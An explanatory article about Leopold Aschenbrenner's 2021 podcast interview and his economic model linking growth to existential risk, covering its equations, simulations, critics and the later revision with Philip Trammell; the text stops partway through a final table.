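# Leopold Aschenbrenner on Existential Risk and Growth: The 2021 Interview and His Later Views

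## What did Aschenbrenner say about risk and growth in 2021, and where?

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a researcher and writer who argued, around 2020 and 2021, that faster economic growth can raise humanity's chance of survival. He took up economics as an undergraduate at Columbia University, where he graduated in 2021, and did research on growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. According to his blog, *For Our Posterity*, he later worked on the Superalignment team at the AI company OpenAI, and then with an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the cognitive work people do.

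An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time, usually a year, that such a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the probability that one ever happens, which one finds by adding up the hazard rate over time. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue in *Existential risk and growth* that faster technological development may raise the hazard rate for a while and still lower cumulative risk. Stagnation, the alternative that worried Aschenbrenner in 2021, is a long halt or near halt in technological progress and economic growth.

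Aschenbrenner's fullest statement from 2021 is a conversation with the podcast host Ben Yeoh. Yeoh published a transcript, rough in places, as *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh*, and Metacast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner on existential risk, German Culture, Valedictorian efficiency* (2021) dates the episode to 23 June 2021. Aschenbrenner does not seem to have appeared on Hear This Idea, Moorhouse and Righetti's podcast, as an April 2026 copy of its feed lists no episode with him. The closest is episode 29, from 17 May 2021, in which Philip Trammell, later his co-author, discusses economic growth under transformative AI.

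### Why growth might help

Aschenbrenner said that growth brings more new technologies and that these can be dangerous, as with nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, which alone would count against growth. But he argued that as people get richer and meet their basic needs, they care more about staying alive and spend more on avoiding risks. Some of that spending buys technology that counters the dangers, such as mRNA vaccines. If they spend enough, the hazard rate stops rising and eventually falls towards zero. The working paper behind the interview derives this rise and fall from a formal model.

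Whether safety spending is enough depends on how fragile the world is. In a very robust world the hazard rate only falls, which Aschenbrenner found hard to square with the weapons people keep inventing. In a very fragile world catastrophe comes however much society spends, for example because nuclear weapons eventually cost $10,000 and the craziest person alive gets one. In a world between these extremes, safety spending can prevent catastrophe. He granted that the fragile case is "quite possible" but set it aside on expected-value grounds. Most of the value at stake is in the middle case, because a civilisation that might survive has far more future to lose than a doomed one, so he thought people should act as if they live in that middle case.

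This argument is about where effort is most worthwhile. It doesn't show that the middle case is likely, or that faster growth would help even in that case. In a 2020 essay, which Cowen excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Aschenbrenner had written that faster growth brings society to safety sooner, so the overall probability of catastrophe "declines!" By the time he spoke to Yeoh, he was more cautious about whether faster growth helps, and he volunteered two objections.

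One reason slower growth might be safer is what he called transition risk. If the danger comes from a single transition, such as the arrival of an AI that determines the future of civilisation, rather than from each level of technology in turn, a slower approach might give humanity time to become a bit wiser first. The other reason is political. Governments coordinate on their own timescale, so regulation may fail to keep pace if the economy speeds up. He still leaned slightly towards his paper's conclusion, because vaccines rather than social distancing ultimately beat the pandemic, but he called it a "very, very open question" and said neither answer would surprise him. The vaccine example gives his view limited support, because COVID-19 left nearly everyone alive to take the vaccine, while an existential catastrophe would allow no second attempt.

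### Seven hundred years or millions

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, greeted the paper with "Bravo!" in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019). He asked readers to put him in touch with Aschenbrenner, who soon had a grant from Cowen's fund, Emergent Ventures. Aschenbrenner nonetheless thought Cowen was badly wrong about how long civilisation will last, and he put the disagreement in the first line of his list of topics in *Benjamin Yeoh Interviews Me (Podcast)*.

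Cowen's position predates the interview. He told Wiblin (2018), in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, that society should maximise the rate of sustainable growth, that the welfare of future people counts as much as anyone's, and that he expected humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Two years later, in *Tyler Cowen*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about his earlier, half-joking estimate of 700 or 800 years. Cowen said the cause of the end would be war with weapons of mass destruction. He argued that a major war is unlikely in any given year but will come over enough years, and that a nuclear weapon may by then cost $50,000. He thought civilisation as we know it could end without every human dying.

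Aschenbrenner first objected that this picture undercuts Cowen's own case for growth. If better technology makes bombs cheap and nothing can contain them, growth brings the end of civilisation sooner. With slower growth, civilisation might last 1,500 years instead of 700. He also objected that the bombs may be containable, perhaps with radiation monitors on every street corner. If so, civilisation could last millions of years, and that possibility should dominate the calculation.

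Arithmetic shows how much the two men disagreed. If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year, expected survival is 1/*h* years, and the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Constant hazard rate per year | Expected survival | Chance of lasting 700 years | Chance of lasting 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 years | 50% | practically zero |
| 0.001% | about 100,000 years | 99.3% | 37% |
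| 0.0001% | about 1,000,000 years | 99.93% | 90% |

Cowen gave no hazard rate, but at a hazard of 0.1% a year, a civilisation has about a 50% chance of surviving 700 years. An expected lifespan of a million years requires a hazard a thousand times smaller. We can hardly distinguish such low hazards using history. A world with a hazard of 0.1% would have avoided catastrophe from 1945 to 2021 about 93% of the time, and a world with 0.001% about 99.9% of the time, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for either man's view.

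A constant hazard also misrepresents what Aschenbrenner hoped for, which was a falling one. Any constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually, but a falling one need not. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and shrinks by 1% every year, the future hazards add up to about 0.1, and civilisation has roughly a 90% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. So he and Cowen could agree about the danger today and still disagree about whether civilisation will last 700 years or millions. They differ on whether defence can outpace destruction, which Cowen doubted because, he told Patel, destroying costs far less than building.

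The value of growth depends on how long the future will last. Aschenbrenner gave Yeoh the example of a century of growth at 1% a year instead of 2%, which would leave an economy about fifty years behind where it would have been. Fifty years is 7% of a 700-year future and 0.05% of a 100,000-year one. A society might accept a good deal of extra danger to avoid that delay if it expected the shorter future, but hardly any if it expected the longer one. Cowen accepted this reasoning. He had told Patel that his argument for growth works only if the time horizon is neither too short nor too long, since people who expect a very long future end up caring only about safety.

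Cowen objected that reasoning from such a long horizon works like Pascal's wager, because a tiny chance of settling galaxies outweighs every consideration about life on Earth. He thought arguments of that form should not persuade us, and he also doubted that humans would ever get far into space. Anyone who shares his suspicion of such arguments can reject Aschenbrenner's conclusion without disputing his calculations. Cowen also denied that growth and safety usually conflict, telling Wiblin that a society that stays poor gets conquered.

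### Nuclear weapons, climate change and AI

Aschenbrenner's order of concern is fairly clear, though he gave no numbered ranking of dangers. He called nuclear war "very underrated", recommended the book on nuclear planning by Daniel Ellsberg, the former war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers, and noted how uncertain the effects of a nuclear winter remain. He thought people underrated biological warfare too. He also thought a conflict on the scale of a third world war was plausible within a few decades, with China as the likely opponent. He said his family history explained some of this. His parents grew up on opposite sides of the Berlin Wall, and his great-grandmother lived just outside Dresden when Allied bombers burned the city.

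Aschenbrenner thought climate change was much less likely to end humanity than a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. In the median scenario, he expected it to cost a few percentage points of GDP and cause a lot of disruption, which people can adapt to. The existential risk comes from less likely scenarios, where carbon causes more warming than expected or warming sets off feedback loops, and he worried that decades of research had done little to narrow that uncertainty. Carbon capture is expensive insurance against those scenarios, and there is no equivalent for nuclear war. He also thought plenty of other people were already working on climate change, which is a reason for a young researcher to choose another problem but has no bearing on how dangerous warming is.

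Aschenbrenner told Yeoh that society at large underrated the risk from AI, and that the effective altruists he talked to (people in a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) probably overrated it. He found it plausible that a language model in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 system, would reach human level within five to ten years, but he doubted that this would change very much. Such a model would help to draft reports and would matter perhaps as much as the internet, but he did not expect a break in the course of civilisation or economic growth of 20% a year: "People have these crazy ideas." In his own summary, he wrote that AI "might be less transformative than some think".

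That was his median guess. He also warned that AI could go many different ways and that superhuman intelligence was possible, and a few minutes earlier he had said that AI could lead to the end of humanity. Because of this uncertainty, he kept AI among the top things to worry about. His forecast was unusual in combining quite short timelines for human-level language models with modest expectations of what they would do.

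### A new Dark Age

By the time of the interview, Aschenbrenner no longer thought the exact growth rate mattered most, but he feared zero growth. He called a return to something like the Dark Ages "a realistic worry", mainly because birth rates are falling and partly because rich people are comfortable enough to feel little need to escape stagnation.

The link between birth rates and growth comes from semi-endogenous growth models, which he associated with the economist Chad Jones. In these models, growth comes from new ideas, and ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He gave the example of Moore's law. Chips kept improving at a steady pace only because the industry put at least ten times as many researchers on the job. Steady growth therefore requires ever more researchers and, in the long run, an ever larger population. He said birth rates had already fallen below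 two children per woman in Europe and America, and that Africa was the only region still well above that level. He mentioned 1.3 children per woman as a possible norm. At that rate, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before, and after four generations less than a fifth of the original number remains, an outcome Jones calls an "Empty Planet".

The fear of an empty planet makes most sense alongside his modest view of AI as the next set of office tools. If machines could do the research themselves, the number of human researchers would no longer limit growth, and falling fertility would threaten it much less.

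He also feared that the decline would sustain itself. Only children tend to want one or two children of their own, so small families become the norm. Jones's work adds an economic reason, using a social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who chooses for all of society to maximise its welfare. If the planner waits too long to encourage births, so few people remain that each further step of growth requires too much research from each of them, and letting the population shrink becomes the best available policy.

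Aschenbrenner wanted governments to give parents $50,000 when a child is born, but he doubted that this would be enough because existing subsidies have had small effects. He blamed low birth rates on a change in values, arguing that secular, educated people in cities have children for their own enjoyment and that one child is enough for that. This is why he was interested in religion. "Maybe we all need to become Mormons," he said, pointing to the Mormon belief that families stay together in heaven. He suggested that secular people could at least celebrate family life as Mormons do. He knew this suggestion had a weakness, since Mormon birth rates have been falling too.

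This fits awkwardly with his case for growth. In the paper, wealth makes people value life more and so pay for safety. In the interview, he agreed that wealth also makes people less religious and less inclined to have children, which in his account is how growth stops. If both effects are real, faster growth brings forward the stagnation as well as the safety, and he did not say which comes first.

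Aschenbrenner included elites in his argument because of their role in research. He said inventors capture only about 2% of the social value of their work, so a society that wastes its most talented people loses far more than those people do. He thought Germany, where he grew up, did this. In his view, it had no university to match Oxford or Cambridge, people there resented anyone who stood out, and it had "no competent leadership class". He thought this would matter if the West's rivalry with China grew worse and Europe had to choose between joining the United States and hiding from the problem. Most of this was based on impressions, but he did cite data from the economist Miguel Urquiola showing that German universities were in decline from the start of the twentieth century, well before the Second World War.

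Throughout, he was talking about civilisation in general. The phrase "fragility of liberal civilisation" does not occur in the interview, and his one direct claim about liberalism was demographic. He told Yeoh that which values survive depends a good deal on which groups have children, and that the fertility of liberalism is "low and falling" (the transcript misprints "fertility" as "fatality"). Yeoh took this for a joke about an existential risk to liberalism, but Aschenbrenner replied, "No but seriously, right?" He had just cited Israel, where he said Orthodox Jews had gone from a very small share of the population to 30% of elementary-school-age children, though he was sceptical of forecasts that such groups will take over the world.

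Aschenbrenner's views on liberal institutions appear instead in *Burkean Longtermism*, an undated essay on his blog. There he writes of the "fragility of civilization", again without the adjective "liberal", and separately treats classical liberalism as a way for societies to correct their mistakes. He argues that many of the most fervent beliefs of the past have not lasted and many of today's will not either, so a society should protect people who live by different ones. He names authoritarian China as a possible existential challenge on the scale of Nazism and Stalinism, and he values American religious liberty because it lets religious groups live apart in "parallel societies". Those groups include the high-fertility ones that, by the interview's reasoning, could come to outnumber liberals, but he does not discuss in the essay what would then happen to the liberties that protected them.

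## How could faster growth make human survival more likely?

The idea that greater wealth eventually makes people safer comes from a model Aschenbrenner built in 2019 as a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He asked for comments on it in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), and described it in full in a paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019). The Global Priorities Institute issued a second version of the paper in 2020. In the model, people produce goods or do research, either for consumption or for safety. Humanity's chance of survival depends on how soon they shift from consumption to safety as they get richer.

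### Why richer people buy more safety

The framework comes from Charles Jones, the economist behind the "Empty Planet" argument. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2016, starts with a game of Russian roulette. One person lives in each generation and decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it kills the person. The gamble is worth taking when

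g > π/(1 − π) × u(c)/(u′(c)c)

Here c is consumption, u(c) is the utility of a period of life (with death counted as zero), and u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the value of that period of life into units of consumption, and dividing again by c expresses it as a multiple of what the person consumes. If that multiple keeps rising, the gamble eventually stops being worth it.

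As an illustration with invented numbers, let u(c) = 2 − 1/c. Then u′(c) = 1/c², and a year of life is worth (2 − 1/c)c² units of consumption.

| Consumption | Value of a year of life | As a multiple of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a 1% chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | about 1% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | about 3% |
| 4 | 28 | 7 | about 7% |

As consumption c rises from 1 to 4, utility rises only from 1 to 1.75, but an extra unit of consumption adds just a sixteenth as much utility as before. People therefore give up consumption much more readily to stay alive. If research raised a person's consumption by 2% but carried a 0.5% chance of killing them, they would take the gamble at c = 1 and c = 2 but refuse it at c = 4.

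The general formula for the utility of consumption c is u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where ū is a constant that makes life worth living and γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. The illustration uses γ = 2 and ū = 2. When γ is above 1, the value of life grows faster than consumption. Aschenbrenner cites studies of asset prices and labour supply, most of which estimate that γ is above 1.

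In a plain-language article, also called *Life and growth*, Jones points out that health spending has risen as a share of GDP in every OECD country with data. That supports the claim about what people want, but someone who pays to prevent a nuclear war has less reason to pay than someone who buys surgery, because everyone else shares the benefit.

### The equations

Jones also adds a second kind of research, which saves lives. Growth in consumption then slows, perhaps from 4% a year to 1%, but never stops. Aschenbrenner changed this model to make consumption itself dangerous, because carbon emissions, powerful AI and hazardous biotechnology are part of how people get rich. He also made the danger depend on totals instead of amounts per person, since climate change depends on total emissions and nuclear winter on the total number of weapons.

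With the time subscripts left out, and with effort spread evenly across the different goods in each sector, the equations are:

Output: C = A^α L_c and H = B^α L_h

Research: Ȧ = (S_a)^λ A^φ and Ḃ = (S_b)^λ B^φ

Hazard rate: δ = δ̄ C^ε H^(−β)

C is total consumption, and H is the total output of safety goods, such as pollution control, arms treaties and laboratory protection. A and B are the stocks of ideas for consumption and for safety, L_c and L_h are the numbers of workers in each sector, and α sets how much output rises as the stock of ideas grows. In the research equations, Ȧ and Ḃ are the new ideas per year, and S_a and S_b are the numbers of scientists in each sector. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, sets how much extra scientists add, and φ, which is below 1, sets how much existing ideas help people find new ones. The population N grows at a constant rate n and supplies all the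 workers and scientists, so people who work on safety are not adding to consumption.

In the hazard equation, δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard rate by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β%. The chance that civilisation never suffers the catastrophe is M_∞ = exp(−∫δ dt), where the integral adds up the hazard rate over all future time. This chance is above zero only if the hazard rate falls fast enough to keep the integral finite.

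Much depends on the difference ε − β, which Aschenbrenner calls the scale effect and treats as a measure of how fragile the world is. If ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, doubling both consumption and safety raises the hazard rate by 7%.

### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Suppose first that society always gives the same share of its workers and scientists to safety. In the long run, output per person grows at rate g in both sectors, and the hazard rate grows at (ε − β)(g + n). The hazard rate therefore falls toward zero without any special effort if ε is below β, but grows without limit if ε is above β.

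Aschenbrenner thought ε was probably above β. He argued that the danger had grown along with the economy over the past century, even though safety efforts rose from almost nothing. He also wrote that he had found no good data on safety spending, so his view is an inference from two trends that nobody has measured well.

Fixed shares are only a benchmark, because people who value their lives more will put more effort into protecting them. Aschenbrenner therefore let a representative person choose the shares so as to maximise their own expected lifetime utility. This person is impatient, discounting the future at a rate ρ each year, and takes no account of population growth. The best division of workers satisfies

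(1 − ℓ)/ℓ = βδṽ/(1 − εδṽ)

where ℓ is the share of workers who produce consumption goods and ṽ is the discounted value of the person's remaining life relative to current consumption. The top of the fraction is the benefit of more safety. The bottom is the benefit of more consumption, minus the danger it causes.

While people are poor, δṽ is small, so nearly everyone works on consumption and the scale effect pushes up the hazard rate, δ. As people get richer, ṽ rises and workers start moving to safety, with scientists following later. At first this only slows the rise in danger. But δṽ cannot exceed 1/ε, because beyond that point the danger added by an extra unit of consumption would outweigh the enjoyment. Once δṽ nears that limit, the hazard rate has to fall about as fast as ṽ rises, which in the long run is (γ − 1) times the growth rate of consumption per person.

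The hazard rate therefore follows an inverted U, which Aschenbrenner named the existential risk Kuznets curve. The environmental Kuznets curve is the similar idea that pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. The dangerous middle stretch is, in his view, what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", when a society is rich enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. He thought extra safety work would do an unusual amount of good at that stage because so few people work on safety then.

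In the long run, nearly everyone in the model works on safety. A reader of the forum post asked how consumption could then keep growing, and Aschenbrenner replied that better technology more than makes up for the shrinking share of people working on consumption. The number of scientists working on consumption keeps rising because the population grows.

He cautioned that the curve plays out over hundreds or thousands of years, so the last century of data is too short to test it. The curve also assumes that society does the best an impatient public could do. Real governments may do much worse, since each country benefits from safety that others provide. He defended the assumption as a rough guide to what institutions would aim at over several centuries.

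If a society stops growing halfway up the curve, it keeps its dangerous technology and its modest safety effort, so the hazard rate stays the same and catastrophe eventually comes. In his 2020 essay "Securing posterity", which he excerpts in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner argues to general readers that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He compares the outcome he hopes for to the conquest of smallpox, which took both wealth and new technology.

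### Speeding up

A hypothetical example shows how faster growth might help. One society spends 200 years at a hazard rate of 0.05% a year, then 200 years at 0.15%, and is safe after that. Its hazards add up to 0.4, so it has a 67% chance of surviving. Another society goes through the same stages twice as fast, so its hazards add up to 0.2 and its chance is 82%. During the second century, the faster society faces three times the slower one's hazard rate, and anyone comparing the two then would conclude that growth was a mistake. The advantage appears only after year 200, when the faster society is safe and the slower one still has two centuries at 0.15% ahead of it. Getting through the dangerous stages sooner remains central to the argument in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 revision.

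In the 2019 model, faster growth makes people richer earlier, so they value their lives more and move to safety earlier. To estimate the size of the effect, Aschenbrenner ran a simulation with γ = 1.5, ε = 0.4, β = 0.3, a discount rate of 2% and population growth of 1%. For output and research he used α = 1, λ = 0.3 and φ = 5/6. He tuned the model so that one year in it roughly resembled the present:

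- A year of life was worth four times a year's consumption, for example $80,000 for someone who consumes $20,000.
- Consumption per person was growing by about 1% a year, and about 95% of workers were producing consumption goods.
- The hazard rate was about 0.1% a year, a common benchmark that he took from the economics of climate change.

From that year on, civilisation had a 19.3% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. He then raised population growth to 2% for thirty years, which left the population about a third larger than it would have been. The hazard rate was higher for hundreds of years but began to fall sooner, and the chance of survival rose to 20.8%. Total hazard fell from about 1.65 to 1.57, or roughly 5%.

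Extra growth helps in the model only if it leaves people permanently richer. Aschenbrenner also simulated a boom, with population growth of 2% for forty years followed by none for forty years. Society ended up where it would have been anyway, but the extra danger along the way lowered its chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points. A temporary slump had the opposite effect. The case for growth therefore applies to lasting gains in population, skills or ideas, but not to an overheated economy.

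Aschenbrenner described the parameter values as illustrative, and a different guess about today's hazard rate would change the survival figures. His method also adds some uncertainty. The equations were too unstable to run forwards, so he solved them backwards from the distant future and searched for an accelerated path that closely matched the original one until growth sped up. He called the match good but imperfect. An effect as small as 1.5 percentage points depends on how close the match was, and an effect of 0.17 points depends on it even more. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it follows from richer people shifting resources to safety sooner. He expected the same pattern from freer trade, better education or more research, though he simulated only population growth.

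### When growth cannot prevent catastrophe

The result needs γ above 1, so that the value of life keeps rising relative to consumption. It also needs the scale effect to be small enough for safety research to overcome:

(ε − β)/β < αλ/(1 − φ)

Population growth enlarges the economy and so adds (ε − β)n to the growth rate of the hazard rate. If nearly everyone works on safety, better safety technology can subtract at most βαλn/(1 − φ). When population growth adds more than safety technology can subtract, the hazard rate rises whatever people do.

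| Case | Fixed share of effort on safety | Share that the impatient public would choose |
|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Hazard rate falls to zero; survival possible | Hazard rate falls to zero; survival possible |
| ε above β, inequality holds, γ above 1 | Hazard rate grows without limit; catastrophe certain | Hazard rate eventually falls to zero; survival possible |
| ε above β, inequality holds, γ at or below 1 | Hazard rate grows without limit; catastrophe certain | Hazard rate levels off or falls too slowly; catastrophe certain |
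| ε so far above β that the inequality fails | Hazard rate grows without limit; catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

In the last case, halting population growth helps only temporarily, because safety research also stalls and the hazard rate stays high. Cutting consumption every year could contain the danger, but people would eventually become so poor that they would rather be dead.

Aschenbrenner found this doomed case "surprisingly possible". He took 0.5 to 2 as a plausible range for αλ/(1 − φ) from earlier work by Jones and Paul Romer. He thought the low end might be more realistic, because other research had found that new ideas are getting much harder to come by. At 0.5, a world with ε = 1/2 and β just under 1/3 is already doomed.

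His simulation implies a value of 1.8, near the top of the range. At that value, the hazard rate in his long-run formula halves about every 280 years. If the value is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, halving takes about 2,500 years. Survival would still be possible, but society would spend far longer in danger. The encouraging simulation therefore relies on research being more productive than he thought likely.

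Aschenbrenner set aside the case in which catastrophe can't be averted, on the same grounds he later gave Yeoh. The paper's 2019 abstract ends by warning that catastrophe may be impossible to avert, but the 2020 abstract omits this warning.

### Growth or patience

Philosophers who worry about extinction usually try to persuade people to care more about the distant future. In the model, this means lowering the discount rate ρ, and Aschenbrenner compared its effect with that of making people richer. Once people are fairly well off and the hazard rate is low, halving ρ roughly doubles ṽ, their concern for staying alive. Doubling consumption multiplies ṽ by about 2^(γ−1).

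If the discount rate starts at 2%, doubling consumption has the same effect as cutting the rate to 1.87% when γ is 1.1, 1.41% when γ is 1.5, 1% when γ is 2, and 0.25% when γ is 4. Extra consumption makes a bigger difference for poorer people than in these examples.

The *Works in Progress* essay gives the comparison as a cut from 2% to 1.4% in its closing paragraphs, which the blog post *Those concerned for posterity should respond with a unified voice* (2020) reproduces. Aschenbrenner suggests there that relieving poverty might, "perhaps", reduce existential risk more effectively than paying for safety directly or urging patience. But his calculation compares effects but not costs. At 1% growth a year, consumption takes seventy years to double, and if γ is close to 1, that doubling has no more effect than a slight increase in patience.

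He also warned in the essay that raising people's concern about catastrophes can backfire. Faster growth makes the next few centuries more dangerous and only later ones safer, so an impatient public that becomes frightened for itself may choose slower growth and leave its descendants with more risk. He thought the United States had already done this to some extent by applying the precautionary principle too zealously. His example was the Food and Drug Administration, whose bureaucracy he blamed for the country's failure to detect the coronavirus in February 2020 and for delays to treatments and vaccines. He concluded that those who care about posterity should answer "we choose growth". However, tests and vaccines are safety goods, so the example is evidence against rules that delay safety technology and gives little support to faster growth in everything else.

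## Does the argument survive its critics?

### One planner or two hundred governments

Aschenbrenner's model has a single decision-maker weigh consumption against danger for the whole world. In a comment that a reader quoted under Aschenbrenner's forum post in November 2020, Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that this means "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A single decision-maker would build no nuclear arsenals, would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop COVID-19 early, and would face no competitive pressure to take risks with AI. Real states arm themselves because they fear conquest, and getting richer does not remove that fear. Shulman thought a world that had solved its conflicts could combine high consumption with very low risk, and that consumption would not be the main factor in a world that had not.

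Governments do seem to spend far less than a planner would. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, reviews the estimates in his May 2026 lecture for the Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction*. He cites calculations by Jones in which spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce the existential risk from AI is worthwhile even for people who place no value on future generations. For the world economy, that is roughly $1 trillion a year. The philosopher Toby Ord put actual spending on existential risk at about $100 million in 2020, a ten-thousandth as much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure is much too low because it leaves out spending on smaller disasters and the consumption that regulation prevents. However, the true figure would have to be thousands of times higher than Ord's to close the gap.

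The best reply to Shulman is that growth can help even if safety policy is not ideal, as long as policy gets stricter as people get richer. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which policy does not respond to wealth. Suppose the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks over time as 1/(1 + t)², however rich people are. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and civilisation has a 14% chance of surviving. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero, because technology grows faster but policy does not tighten any faster.

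The argument depends a good deal on what safety policy responds to. Hospitals and seat belts improve as incomes rise, but arms control may depend more on trust between rival governments, which develops at its own pace. Most of Shulman's examples are closer to arms control. "Existential Risk and Growth" concedes in its conclusion that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could make slower growth safer.

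### Can the curve end the time of perils?

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, calls the existential risk Kuznets curve "among the best arguments" that today's danger is temporary. He shows that anyone who believes both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable must also believe the danger will end soon. In one example, the risk is 20% a century now and falls to 0.1% a century once the danger has passed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Aschenbrenner's curve takes hundreds or thousands of years to unfold, so even if he is right about its shape, risk may fall too late to make reducing it astronomically valuable.

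Thorstad also doubts the shape of the risk curve. In the original model the danger comes from total consumption, which fits climate change. Most people who expect a catastrophe worry about engineered pandemics and rogue AI, where the danger comes from technology, and results about one kind of risk need not apply to the other. Safety technology can also be dangerous. Stopping a large asteroid would take a deflection system, however much labour was available, but that system could also push asteroids towards Earth, which Ord thinks is the greater risk. Thorstad also shares Shulman's doubt that societies will spend what they should on safety.

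### The revision with Trammell

Philip Trammell, who had supervised the original project, rebuilt the model with Aschenbrenner. Their version of December 2024 cites Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft, and they say they believe the new model is robust to it. The main changes are these:

| | 2020 model | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Where growth comes from | Scientists, whose numbers rise with the population | Technology improves at a rate fixed from outside |
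| Where danger comes from | Total consumption | The level of technology and, in a second version, the speed of progress |
| What safety costs | Workers and scientists move to a safety sector | People give up part of the consumption that technology makes possible |
| Why faster growth helps | A simulation of extra population growth | A proof for any speeding up of technology, if danger depends only on its level |
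| Survival in the main simulation | 19.3% | About 65% |

The new equations are shorter and give α and β new meanings. Consumption is C = Ax, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. The hazard rate is δ = δ̄A^α x^β. If people hold consumption constant and put every gain from new technology into safety, the hazard rate changes in proportion to A^(α−β), so it falls only if β is greater than α. The authors assume that it is, because otherwise catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to nothing.

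The revised model answers Thorstad's complaint about consumption, since technology now drives the risk directly. It answers the asteroid example less well. Someone who thinks safety measures often create new dangers can deny that β is greater than α, and the authors offer no measurement to settle the question. The complaint about underspending remains, as they admit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two reasons why faster growth lowers risk. The simpler one is that society spends less time at each level of technology. If the hazard rate depends only on that level, cumulative risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

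∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology improves. As with the two societies in the previous section, doubling the speed halves the sum, whatever the shape of the curve. For example, an invented total of 0.70 would fall to 0.35, raising the chance of survival from about 50% to about 70%. If the sum is infinite, civilisation is doomed at either speed, so faster growth does not reduce its chance of long-run survival. The paper also considers a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

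The other reason is that richer people will pay more for safety, as in the original model. The revision adds that people who expect faster growth later value the future more, so they accept stricter safety rules before they get richer.

In the authors' simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. Jumping ten years ahead would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Oddly, the best policy until the peak is to give up nothing for safety. The authors acknowledge this and say a different hazard function would remove it without changing the long-run results. As it stands, the simulation would be hard to use as a guide to policy today.

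The same simulation gives a rough estimate of how much Shulman's objection matters. Suppose the world consists of twenty equal countries and each counts only the benefit to its own citizens, a twentieth of the total. The hazard rate then peaks about a century later, at around 1.5% a year, and the chance of survival falls from 65% to a few per cent. Faster growth still helps, because each country spends more on safety as it gets richer. But better cooperation would help far more, which is a reason to work on treaties before growth rates.

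### When the danger is a single technology

A curve that spans centuries may be a poor guide to AGI. In a comment on Aschenbrenner's post, a reader called riceissa pointed out that the post's graph shows faster growth raising the risk of extinction over the next hundred years. Another reader, who defended the model, agreed that the later benefits may never come if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years.

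The height of the peak does not settle whether to rush. Suppose, for illustration, that developing AGI carries a 50% risk of catastrophe but makes the world safe if none occurs, and that the hazard rate without AGI stays at 0.1% a year. A world that never builds AGI faces less cumulative risk for about 700 years, but catastrophe is eventually certain. Under these assumptions, building AGI makes sense for people who care only about whether humanity ultimately survives, but not for those who care mainly about their grandchildren.

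Most proposals to slow down are for a delay, however, and a delay can add little risk. In this example, waiting a century carries about a 10% chance of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of developing AGI safely from 50% to more than about 55%. In the forum thread, Trammell supposed a much lower background risk of 1% a century, mostly from existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate, and guessed that halting growth would cut it only to 0.8%. His point was that stopping achieves little. But with a background risk that low, waiting a century carries less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and even a slight improvement in AI safety would outweigh it.

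The revised paper treats this kind of danger as transition risk, which comes from making new technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides give as examples a frontier virology lab and an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. If each discovery carries a fixed risk, speed makes no difference, just as ten rounds of Russian roulette are equally deadly in an hour or a year. *AI acceleration*, an article on the 2024 paper in the newsletter Faster, please!, misses this. It argues that if making AI safe takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces the exposure. That is true of danger that builds up with time, but the risk from the steps themselves stays the same, or grows if haste makes each one riskier.

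Haste can be added to the earlier illustration. Let g be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1, over a fixed stretch of technology. The danger of existing technology contributes a/g to the summed hazard, because faster progress means less time exposed to it. Suppose there is also a yearly hazard that grows with the square of the speed. The time taken shrinks as 1/g, so this part adds up to bg, and the total is

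a/g + bg

This is smallest when g = √(a/b). The table keeps a at 0.70 and uses invented values of b.

| Speed (today = 1) | No danger from haste (b = 0) | Some danger (b = 0.175) | Great danger (b = 2.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% survival | 23% | 6% |
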